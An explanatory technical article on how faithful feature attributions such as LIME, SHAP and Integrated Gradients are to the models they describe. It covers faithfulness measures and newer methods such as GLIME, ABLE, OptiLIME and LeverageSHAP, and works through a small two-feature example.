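# Making feature attributions and local explanations more faithful to the model

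## What a local explanation claims and how its faithfulness is measured

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features might be the words of a message, the pixels of an X-ray or the entries on a loan application. An attribution is a local explanation because it covers a single input, and the scores for another input may be quite different. People use attributions because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to work out the reason for a prediction from the model's parameters.

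*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example of an attribution revealing a flaw in a classifier. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. The attribution for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

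A finding like that is useful only if the scores match what the classifier does, and many people who receive an attribution cannot check whether they do. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must send the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor scored, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with an attribution method, in which case a wrong attribution would give the applicant the wrong reasons.

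### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes or would do, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that confusing the two is dangerous, and gave the example of a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. They also argued that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it.

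Showing that people work better with explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

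In measurements, too, one method can score higher than another on one of the two properties and lower on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. On film reviews, a network's attention weights (the weights with which it pools its representations of the words) agreed with the human markings better than the scores of LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input. Agreement was 0.417 for attention, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest cut the model's confidence by 0.187, averaged over several removal sizes, compared with 0.129 for attention.

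Stability is separate from faithfulness. It measures how little an explanation changes when the random seed changes or the input changes slightly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures these separately, using the cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs on one input and between explanations of neighbouring inputs. A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless, and faithful scores should change where the model's behaviour changes sharply between neighbouring inputs. Instability across random seeds is a more serious problem, because the model and the input stay the same.

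Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose a mismatch. They called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a specified family of interventions and a specified tolerance. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within that tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in the same way.

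### Three methods applied to one small model

Most later repairs start from methods that appeared in 2016 and 2017. A model with two features is enough to show what each one computes:

f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂

The input to explain is (1, 1). The reference input, which supplies the values for features treated as missing, is (0, 0). A coalition is the set of features left in place while the others are missing, so two features give four coalitions. The model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone and 6 with both. The separate effects add up to 3. The other 3 appears only when both features are present. It is an interaction, an effect that no sum of separate effects reproduces.

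Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It needs no access to the model's internals. The user divides the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and the program switches off random subsets of them, deleting words or greying out patches. It records the model's output each time and then fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near this input. Usually the surrogate g is linear, and its coefficients are the attributions. The fit minimises

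Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(m)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the altered inputs z, m is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts stayed on, D is the distance from the original input x, and Ω limits the number of non-zero coefficients. The weight π makes altered inputs close to the original count for more, and the kernel width σ sets how fast that weight falls off.

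LIME's scores depend heavily on the kernel width, σ. Suppose LIME uses all four coalitions of the small model, with a constant term, no limit on coefficients and a squared distance equal to the number of missing features. Its scores are then 1 + 3s and 2 + 3s, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). For the same model, a very wide kernel gives 2.5 and 3.5, a width of 1 gives about 3.19 and 4.19, and a very narrow kernel gives 4 and 5. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also reports experiments in which slight changes of width could alter LIME's coefficients considerably, and notes that a user who does not know the true local importance has no firm basis for choosing a width.

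The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, it is a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which the features could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i, and d is the number of features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition, so it determines what "missing" means. In the small model, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 2.5. Similarly, x₂ adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, which averages to 3.5, so each feature receives half of the interaction.

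An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ outputs, more than a million for 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP, and offered a shortcut called KernelSHAP. They proved that a linear fit like LIME's returns the Shapley values exactly if it drops the penalty Ω and gives each coalition of k features the weight

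π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, and so does a coalition of nine. LIME's weights, by contrast, only fall as more features go missing. For the empty and the full coalition the formula gives infinite weight, which forces the fit to match those two outputs. In the small model that leaves two coalitions with equal weight, so the task is to minimise (1 − φ₁)² + (2 − φ₂)² while φ₁ + φ₂ = 6. The solution is again 2.5 and 3.5. For larger models the program samples coalitions and solves the regression approximately.

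Integrated Gradients is for models with usable derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, began from a defect of the plain gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Their example is a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole output. They therefore averaged the gradient along the straight line from the reference input r to the input x:

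IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α. The gradient for x₁ is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5, and the gradient for x₂ is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network approximate the integral.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that their attributions sum to the prediction minus the output at the reference input (here, 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 − 0). Completeness fixes only the total, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods need not show how the output responds to a change in one feature. The two methods can also disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley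 values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 3.5 | Average rise in output when the feature joins, over both orders |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 3.5 | Share of the rise from 0 to 6 as both features grow together |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | Rate of change for a tiny change in one feature |
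| Deleting one feature | 4 | 5 | Fall in output when that feature alone goes to 0 |
| Best additive fit | 2.5 | 3.5 | Coefficients of the linear rule closest to all four outputs, with constant −0.75 |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient and deletion scores sum to 9, more than the output of 6, because each feature gets the whole interaction. They suit someone who wants to know how much the output would change without one feature, but not someone who wants to divide the output among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a similar two-feature case that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only where the methods share the same assumptions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reduces the assumptions for a class of methods to three independent choices: how to remove features, which output to observe, and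 how to summarise the changes.

### Measures of faithfulness

Surrogate fidelity is how well a local surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on a stated set of nearby inputs. The usual figure is

R² = 1 − Σ (f − g)² / Σ (f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the model's mean output on the set. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. The best additive fit to the small model predicts −0.75, 1.75, 2.75 and 5.25 in place of 0, 1, 2 and 6, which gives an R² of about 0.89. The missing 0.11 is due to the interaction, and no amount of further sampling would recover it with an additive rule.

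An R² is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was computed on. *ABLE* (2025), which fits surrogates to adversarial pairs of inputs, evaluates each comparison method on a neighbourhood sampled by that method's own procedure, so two values in the same row of its results can refer to different inputs.

Researchers who try to estimate Shapley values with less computation measure the error against exact values, often as a mean squared difference. They can obtain the exact values by enumeration when there are few features, or from TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes them efficiently for tree ensembles. This error measures how accurately the Shapley values were computed, but it doesn't test the choice of value function. It can also conflict with R². Used as a surrogate for the small model with a constant of 0, the exact Shapley values predict 2.5 and 3.5 for the single features, where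 the model's outputs are 1 and 2. Their R² is only about 0.78, even though their error against the Shapley values is zero.

Other measures alter the input and record how the output changes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests for images. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. They wanted a test without human annotators because, if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, comparing the map with a box drawn around the car would penalise it for correctly highlighting the road.

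The fill for removed pixels can affect the classifier's prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred copy of the image because an oval region restored onto a plain canvas might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant value because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

DeYoung and colleagues defined a related pair of measures for text. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, and should be low. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words).

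Every calculation in the table ranks x₂ first in the small model, so the test results are the same whichever method supplied the scores. Deletion takes the output from 6 to 1 to 0, and insertion takes it from 0 to 2 to 6. For the top feature, comprehensiveness is 5 and sufficiency is 4. Scores of 0.1 for x₁ and 5.9 for x₂ would also give these results, because the tests use only the order of the features and ignore the sizes of the scores.

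They also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its output may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two causes with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing pixels at random.

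On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their network had 76.68% accuracy. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop was evidently due to the strangeness of the altered images rather than to lost information. Retraining has its own drawback, since the new network is not the one that the attribution described. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also showed that processing an attribution can improve its ROAR score even when the processing adds no information about the model.

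Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. Shanklin and colleagues proved this with a four-feature model whose output is 20 and falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 when the first, second, third or fourth feature is removed. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts those falls exactly, but its top two features alone yield an output of only 1. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) predicts the falls badly but scores best on sufficiency, because its top two features alone yield 7. The attribution (2, 1, 4, 3) scores best on comprehensiveness, because removing its top two features lowers the output by 19.

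They attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanation. A highlighted set of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it. They propose deciding which claim the explanation should make based on how someone will use it, then choosing the test. That seems right, though it leaves a lot of work to whoever has to specify the use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

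### Where unfaithfulness comes from

An additive list of scores cannot express interactions between features. Apart from this limitation, attributions go wrong for three main reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

One reason is too few samples, or samples in the wrong places. Four model outputs cover every coalition in the two-feature example, but a 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ coalitions, and LIME or KernelSHAP will try perhaps a few thousand of them. Changing the random seed changes which ones are tried. LIME also draws many altered inputs far from the original and then gives them little weight, so even a large sample can contain few points that have much effect on the explanation. The number of parts the input is divided into also matters. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that the method used to divide a scanned page into regions was the main influence on whether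 repeated LIME runs agreed. Patches of similar pixels broke the text into many irregular pieces, while regions that followed the document's layout were often fewer and gave more consistent scores.

Another reason is that the definition of "missing" does not fit the user's question. More samples do not fix this, because they only bring the estimate closer to the answer that the value function defines. If the reference input for the small model is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 5. These scores are useful to a loan applicant who already has x₁ and wonders about x₂, but misleading to one who starts with neither.

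SHAP has a similar problem. Lundberg and Lee defined the output for a coalition of features as the model's average prediction given the values of those features. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it by filling in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey stress that the definition and the approximation generally yield different Shapley values when features are correlated, so a report of "the Shapley value" is incomplete if it omits which one was used.

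The remaining reason is out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1. The small model then agrees with the simpler model 6·x₁ on every input in the data. Yet the Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5 for the small model and 6 and 0 for the simpler one, entirely because their outputs differ at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both sets of values are correct for their formulas. In a trained network, though, the outputs at such points are by-products of training that the data doesn't constrain, and Sundararajan and colleagues already suspected in 2017 that they would distort Shapley values. The problem can be reduced by filling in missing features with realistic values when computing the explanation, or by training the model on inputs with gaps. Training on gaps also lets the user keep treating "missing"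 as a deleted word or a blanked-out patch.

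## How GLIME and ABLE change where LIME samples

LIME draws samples and then weights them by how close they are to the original input. GLIME instead draws close inputs more often. ABLE looks for pairs of inputs on either side of the nearest point where the model's decision changes.

### Why LIME's weights can collapse on images

For an image, LIME keeps or blanks out each region with equal probability, so most samples lose about half their regions. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, calculated that such samples get almost no weight. They used Euclidean distance, whose square is the number of missing regions, and LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25. Each missing region then multiplies the weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. In an image with 20 regions, a sample that keeps half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

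Samples with at most one missing region carry far more weight than typical samples, but only about 2 draws in 100,000 produce one, so LIME's software, which draws 1,000 samples per image by default, rarely includes one. The weighted errors therefore add up to almost zero. The software also adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients and does not shrink when the weights are small. Minimising the total then mostly minimises the penalty, so all the scores shrink towards zero and their order depends on chance differences between samples.

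On one photograph, the top regions from two random seeds had a Jaccard index below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples. This index is the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either. Across 100 ImageNet images with ten seeds each, the index for the 20 highest-scoring regions was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the weights made LIME more stable at this width, but removing the penalty helped only slightly. The penalty is therefore only part of the problem, because without it the fit depends on the few samples that happen to weigh more than the rest. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) had already found in *OptiLIME* that the penalty distorts LIME's scores at small widths. They argued for dropping it because a ridge penalty is meant for noisy data and a model's outputs contain no noise.

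How far this diagnosis applies depends on the distance measure. Tan and colleagues set LIME to use Euclidean distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues recommended for images, according to SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*. But LIME's documentation gives cosine distance as the default for images. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) give a formula for the resulting weights, under which a sample with half its regions missing is at a distance of 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, and has a weight of about 0.5. They treat the penalty as negligible for a typical run with 1,000 samples and about 100 regions. With the default settings, users therefore don't face the collapse that Tan and colleagues describe.

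With cosine distance, though, half-blank images dominate the fit, so the scores may not describe how the model behaves near the original image. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a detector that outputs 1 only if every part of a shape is bright. If the shape covers four regions, LIME gives each region a score of about 1/8, because a random sample rarely keeps the other three. But removing any one of them from the original image changes the output from 1 to 0.

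Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, found a further problem when the regions are small. Their network recognised a hyena with 99.46% probability. As they divided the photograph into 50, 100, 150 and then 200 regions, the network's output varied less and less across the samples, and the scores became small and nearly uniform, presumably because small patches filled with their own average colour still look like a hyena. Their fix is to draw the number of kept regions uniformly, so that images with one region missing are as common as half-blank ones. To leave LIME's target unchanged, they multiply each sample's weight by a correction factor. For a sample with one of 50 regions missing, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the scores still mostly reflect the network's output on half-blank images.

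### Drawing nearby samples more often

GLIME-Binomial, the version of GLIME closest to LIME, keeps LIME's objective and changes only how it collects samples. It relies on a rearrangement of LIME's average weighted error:

Σ 2⁻ᵈ · π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² = Z · Σ P(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with P(z) = 2⁻ᵈ · π(z) / Z

Both sums run over all 2ᵈ ways of keeping or removing d regions. On the left, every sample is equally likely and has a weight, while on the right, the weight is part of the probability P of drawing the sample. Z is the average weight, a constant, so the same surrogate g minimises both sides. This is exact only if the penalty is scaled by the same factor, but a fixed penalty matters less as samples accumulate, so both methods approach the same scores. KernelSHAP fits into the same framework.

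Drawing from P is easy with Euclidean distance, because the weight is a product of one factor per missing region. GLIME-Binomial simply keeps each region independently with probability

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The same s appeared in LIME's scores for the small two-feature model. At a width of 1, s is about 0.73. GLIME keeps each feature 73% of the time, while LIME keeps it half the time and corrects with weights. With both methods, the scores for the two features approach 3.19 and 4.19.

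GLIME converges with fewer samples than LIME because it weights them all equally. With 20 regions and a width of 1, 1,000 of LIME's samples are worth only about 21 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σπ)² / Σπ². Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how many samples each method needs. LIME's bound contains the factor 2⁸ᵈ · exp(8/σ²), while GLIME-Binomial's contains exp(4/σ²) and otherwise grows only as a power of d, apart from a logarithm. These sample counts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they don't prove that LIME needs exponentially more samples. GLIME-Binomial's bound is also far too large to be practical at a width of 0.25, where exp(4/σ²) is about 6 × 10²⁷.

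In the ImageNet experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. But at a width of 0.25 that stability may mean little, because the probability of keeping a region is 0.9999999 and nearly every sample is the unaltered image. With 40 regions, only about one in 200 runs of 1,024 samples would include an altered image. If the experiments followed the formula, the ten seeds agreed because they all fitted the same unaltered image. The results at other widths fit this reading: with 1,024 samples, the Jaccard index was 0.998 at a width of 0.25, but 0.772 at 0.5 and 0.661 at 5. In the two-feature model, GLIME-Binomial would need more than four million draws on average to produce its first altered input at a width of 0.25. LIME would usually cover all four coalitions in about a dozen draws and, without the penalty, give the correct scores of 4 and 5. The advantage of GLIME-Binomial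 is more convincing at intermediate widths, where its samples vary and it was still more stable than LIME.

The evidence on fidelity is also hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues report an R² near zero for LIME at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and much higher values for GLIME. For LIME, they used the R² that the software computes on LIME's own samples. For GLIME, they describe drawing new points from a ball around the image and calculating 1 / (1 + mean squared error). On that scale, a surrogate that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would score at least 0.8. They also asked ten people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. For images the network had misclassified, GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

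Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of blanking out regions. It needs no reference input to fill missing regions, which removes a source of disagreement. When Tan and colleagues ran LIME with six different fills, the index for the top region stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. But GLIME-Gauss scores describe how the output responds to slight noise, so they may not help someone who wants to know what would happen if a region were absent.

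Before GLIME, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) had already proved in *S-LIME* that weighting and sampling are equivalent, and had also moved to continuous changes. For images, their method fades each region part of the way to black. As the neighbourhood shrinks, its scores approach the gradient, whereas LIME's become zero. (Another method with the same name uses a hypothesis test to decide how many samples LIME needs.)

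S-LIME was tested on models simple enough to show which features they use, which is better evidence than R² alone. On Compas, a tabular dataset, S-LIME's top features included every feature that a logistic regression used, while LIME's included 52% of them. For a decision tree on the same data, the two methods scored 66% and 65%. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation gives no feature any weight. S-LIME also cannot explain text classifiers, because a word cannot be partly present.

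### Fitting the surrogate to the decision boundary

The paper that introduced *ABLE*, accepted for the KDD 2026 conference, starts from a different complaint. If an input is far from any decision boundary, all the samples near it may get the same label, and a surrogate can reproduce those labels without showing what would change them. ABLE, short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, therefore builds its training set at the boundary:

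1. Add Gaussian noise to the input to make 150 neighbours, none more than 0.2 away on features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each neighbour, search for a minimal change that flips the model's label.
3. From the flipped point, search for another minimal change that restores the original label. This gives two points close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the labels of the resulting 300 points, and use its coefficients as the attributions.

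Steps 2 and 3 use adversarial attacks, algorithms for finding small changes that alter a prediction. One variant uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step based on the gradient and tries a larger step if the label does not flip. Another uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. A third uses a form of DeepFool, which estimates the shortest route to the boundary, and a fourth uses HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's outputs.

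The experiments covered six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network, for a total of 18 models. They used 100 test inputs per dataset and repeated everything with ten random seeds. Stability was measured as the Jaccard index between the top five features for an input and the top five for a slightly noisy copy of it.

| Method | Where its samples come from | Average R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
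| ABLE with PGD | Both sides of the nearby boundary | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with FGSM | Both sides of the nearby boundary | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| CALIME | Inputs that respect causal relations inferred from a reference dataset | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| USLIME | Inputs where the model is uncertain, preferably near the original | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| LIME | Random inputs, weighted by distance | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | Random inputs, more often near the original | 0.502 | 0.903 |

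ABLE with PGD had a higher R² than every comparison method on 15 of the 18 models. The three exceptions all used TabNet, an attention-based network for tables. On one of them, trained to predict income, LIME had an R² of 0.946, while ABLE with PGD had only 0.752.

*ABLE* also reports that its FGSM variant needs only 300 model queries, against about 5,000 for LIME and GLIME. The R² of 0.906 comes from the slower PGD variant, not from FGSM. The 300 queries include only the final training points, so any attack that has to be retried with a larger step would add more. On the simplest network, FGSM took 0.12 seconds per explanation, PGD 1.37 and LIME 0.11. CALIME took 52 seconds, mostly to infer the causal relations.

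The theory suggests why GLIME's R² is no better than LIME's here. For tables, LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. In the breast-cancer data, which has 30 numerical columns, a typical LIME sample therefore has a weight of about 0.03, far larger than 10⁻⁷⁰. With thousands of usable samples, LIME is probably already close to the limit it shares with GLIME, so GLIME's faster convergence to the same surrogate doesn't improve the fit.

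The gap between ABLE and LIME is harder to interpret because their R² values come from different neighbourhoods. By default, LIME samples numerical columns around the average of the training data, not around the input. In the breast-cancer data, that puts a typical sample nearly 8 units from the input, while ABLE's test points lie within 0.2. Almost any smooth function is easier to fit with a simple curve over the smaller distance. ABLE's R² fell only from 0.908 to 0.890 when the radius grew from 0.2 to 1, so it also fits well beyond the smallest neighbourhoods, but a radius of 1 is still much less than 8. The averages of 0.906 and 0.502 therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from the adversarial pairs. Measuring that would require scoring all the surrogates on the same points.

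ABLE's high R² is also puzzling. The test compares the logistic regression's probabilities with the model's probabilities around the input, but the regression is fitted only to the labels of points beside the boundary. Close agreement would be surprising for an input far from the boundary, and results broken down by distance from the boundary would help explain the high R².

Even a perfect description of the nearest boundary doesn't describe how the function behaves at the input. Suppose a lender approves an application when the output of the two-feature model exceeds 1. At the input (1, 1), the output is 6 and the slopes are 4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which makes x₂ 1.25 times as important as x₁. At the nearest point where the decision changes, about (0.74, 0.06), the slopes are about 1.2 and 4.2, which makes x₂ about 3.5 times as important. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but the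 one at the boundary is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would reverse the decision, and the one at the input to an analyst who wants to know what changes the risk score.

The nearest boundary is useful to the applicant only if the points on it are possible. *ABLE* lists three of its datasets as containing only categorical features, and converts the categories to numbers before adding noise. A point partway between the codes for two categories describes no real mushroom or car, and the training data contains nothing like it. The attacks may therefore find boundaries that exist only among out-of-distribution inputs.

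### Neighbourhood width, fit and nonlinear surrogates

Concentrating samples near the input usually helps a linear surrogate fit better, because a smooth function looks straighter close up. But the surrogate's slopes then depend on small differences between similar inputs, and they vary more from run to run. On a one-dimensional curve, Visani and colleagues found that R² fell and stability rose as the kernel width grew.

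With OptiLIME, the user chooses an R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the largest width that reaches it. In a test on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 medical features, the searches for two patients took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop and settled on different widths. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for the patient aged 65, but only 0.79 for the patient aged 49. Part of that difference may come from the widths rather than the patients, because the two explanations cover neighbourhoods of different sizes.

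No single default width is likely to work for every input. In one of their time-series experiments, Gaudel and colleagues found that the best widths for three inputs to the same network were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. They also found that the width with the highest R² tended to best recover the features a model was known to use. This supports OptiLIME's reliance on R², at least for choosing between widths for one method. The results also show why R² can appear to rise with width in some experiments and fall in others. LIME's surrogate becomes trivial when the width is too small, and fits badly when the neighbourhood contains too much curvature.

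A more flexible surrogate can fit a larger neighbourhood. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, which uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, made of straight segments joined at points chosen from the data. HF-LIME samples directly from a ball around the input, as the earlier, linear method LEMON does. Unlike the ABLE experiments, the paper's experiments scored all the methods on equivalent neighbourhoods, with 50,000 points for each input. Across five datasets, three classifiers and six widths, LEMON's error was on average 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% below. Better sampling therefore accounts for most of the improvement over LIME, though the nonlinear surrogate cut the remaining error by about a third.

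Some of LIME's errors in that comparison are suspiciously large. On the breast-cancer data, its root mean squared error for predicted probabilities reached 0.985, although always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. Either the surrogate extrapolated badly or its setup did not suit the test.

A better fit also doesn't guarantee better attributions. HF-LIME scores a feature by summing the coefficients of all the segments that involve it, including segments that have no effect at the input. If the output falls with slope 2 on one side of a threshold and rises with slope 2 on the other, both coefficients are 2. Even if the surrogate reproduces the model perfectly, the feature gets a score of 4, while the slope at the input is only 2 or −2.

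Tree surrogates also allow curvature and interactions, by dividing the neighbourhood with a series of thresholds. LORE extracts a rule from a local decision tree, and LIMEtree fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* converts an ordinary tree into a small network with gradual thresholds, then adjusts it to match the model. This surrogate had a higher R² than a linear one on seven of eight datasets. The largest gain was on Californian house prices, from 0.297 to 0.960, although an ordinary tree already reached 0.890. The linear surrogate did better on house prices in Ames, Iowa, at 0.865 against 0.713.

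The neural trees were less stable than linear surrogates on all eight datasets. The difference was usually small, but on handwritten digits the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.980 to 0.816. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* suggests that this variation could be useful, because it increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But that would require running the method many times and reliably recognising the best result, so it wouldn't help someone who receives the explanation from a single run.

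## Estimating Shapley values with less error

Once someone has chosen a value function, each Shapley value is a definite number, so researchers can measure an estimate's error. A LIME score has no single correct value because it depends on the neighbourhood the user picks.

Computing that number exactly is slow, because all 2ᵈ coalitions have a non-zero weight in every feature's score. An exact method can't skip any of them unless the model's structure makes some outputs predictable. A 14-word film review has 16,384 coalitions, which a small network can process, but a table with 30 columns has about a billion. TreeSHAP computes exact scores for decision trees. For other models, estimators evaluate a few hundred or a few thousand coalitions and approximate the scores from those outputs.

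An estimator succeeds here if it comes close to the exact Shapley value of a chosen value function, but this does not show that the value describes the model's behaviour. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, say their work starts once the value function is fixed, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, also do not address how to choose it. For the small two-feature model, a perfect estimator would return either 2.5 and 3.5 or 0 and 5, depending on the reference input.

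Even benchmarks that use the same data can define missing features differently, which generally changes the exact Shapley values to be estimated. Two benchmarks use the same table of crime figures for US communities. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) defined missing features through the paths that data take inside the trees, while *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) filled them in from 50 other rows of the table.

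### Spending a limited number of evaluations

Permutation sampling, the simplest estimator, adds the features in random orders and averages how much each one changes the output. Each output helps to estimate at most two features' scores. KernelSHAP uses each output to help estimate all the scores, by fitting them together in its weighted regression. It draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weight in that regression, so with ten features, about 20% of its draws contain a single feature and only about 7% contain five.

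Mayer and Wüthrich proved that KernelSHAP's errors approach a normal distribution whose width shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Their formula for the width closely matched simulations with four features, even at 256 draws, and could be used to put error bars on attributions. But four features have only 16 coalitions, so evaluating each one once would have given the exact answer. The standard SHAP software reduces this repetition by evaluating every coalition of a given size once when the budget allows.

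Musco and Witter replaced the heuristic sampling probabilities with ones based on leverage, which measures how strongly a data point can influence a regression's fit. Sampling points in proportion to their leverage is a standard way to approximate a very large regression from a small sample. Musco and Witter proved that a coalition of k features always has leverage 1 / C(d, k), so there is no need to calculate it separately for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions. Since C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of that size, every size is equally likely. Their method, LeverageSHAP, therefore picks a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, each size from one to nine gets 11% of the draws.

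With a number of evaluations roughly proportional to d · log d, LeverageSHAP's regression is guaranteed to fit almost as well as one that uses all the coalitions. The bound on the error of the scores also depends on how far the value function is from additive, so it is weakest for models with strong interactions. The experiments showed the same pattern.

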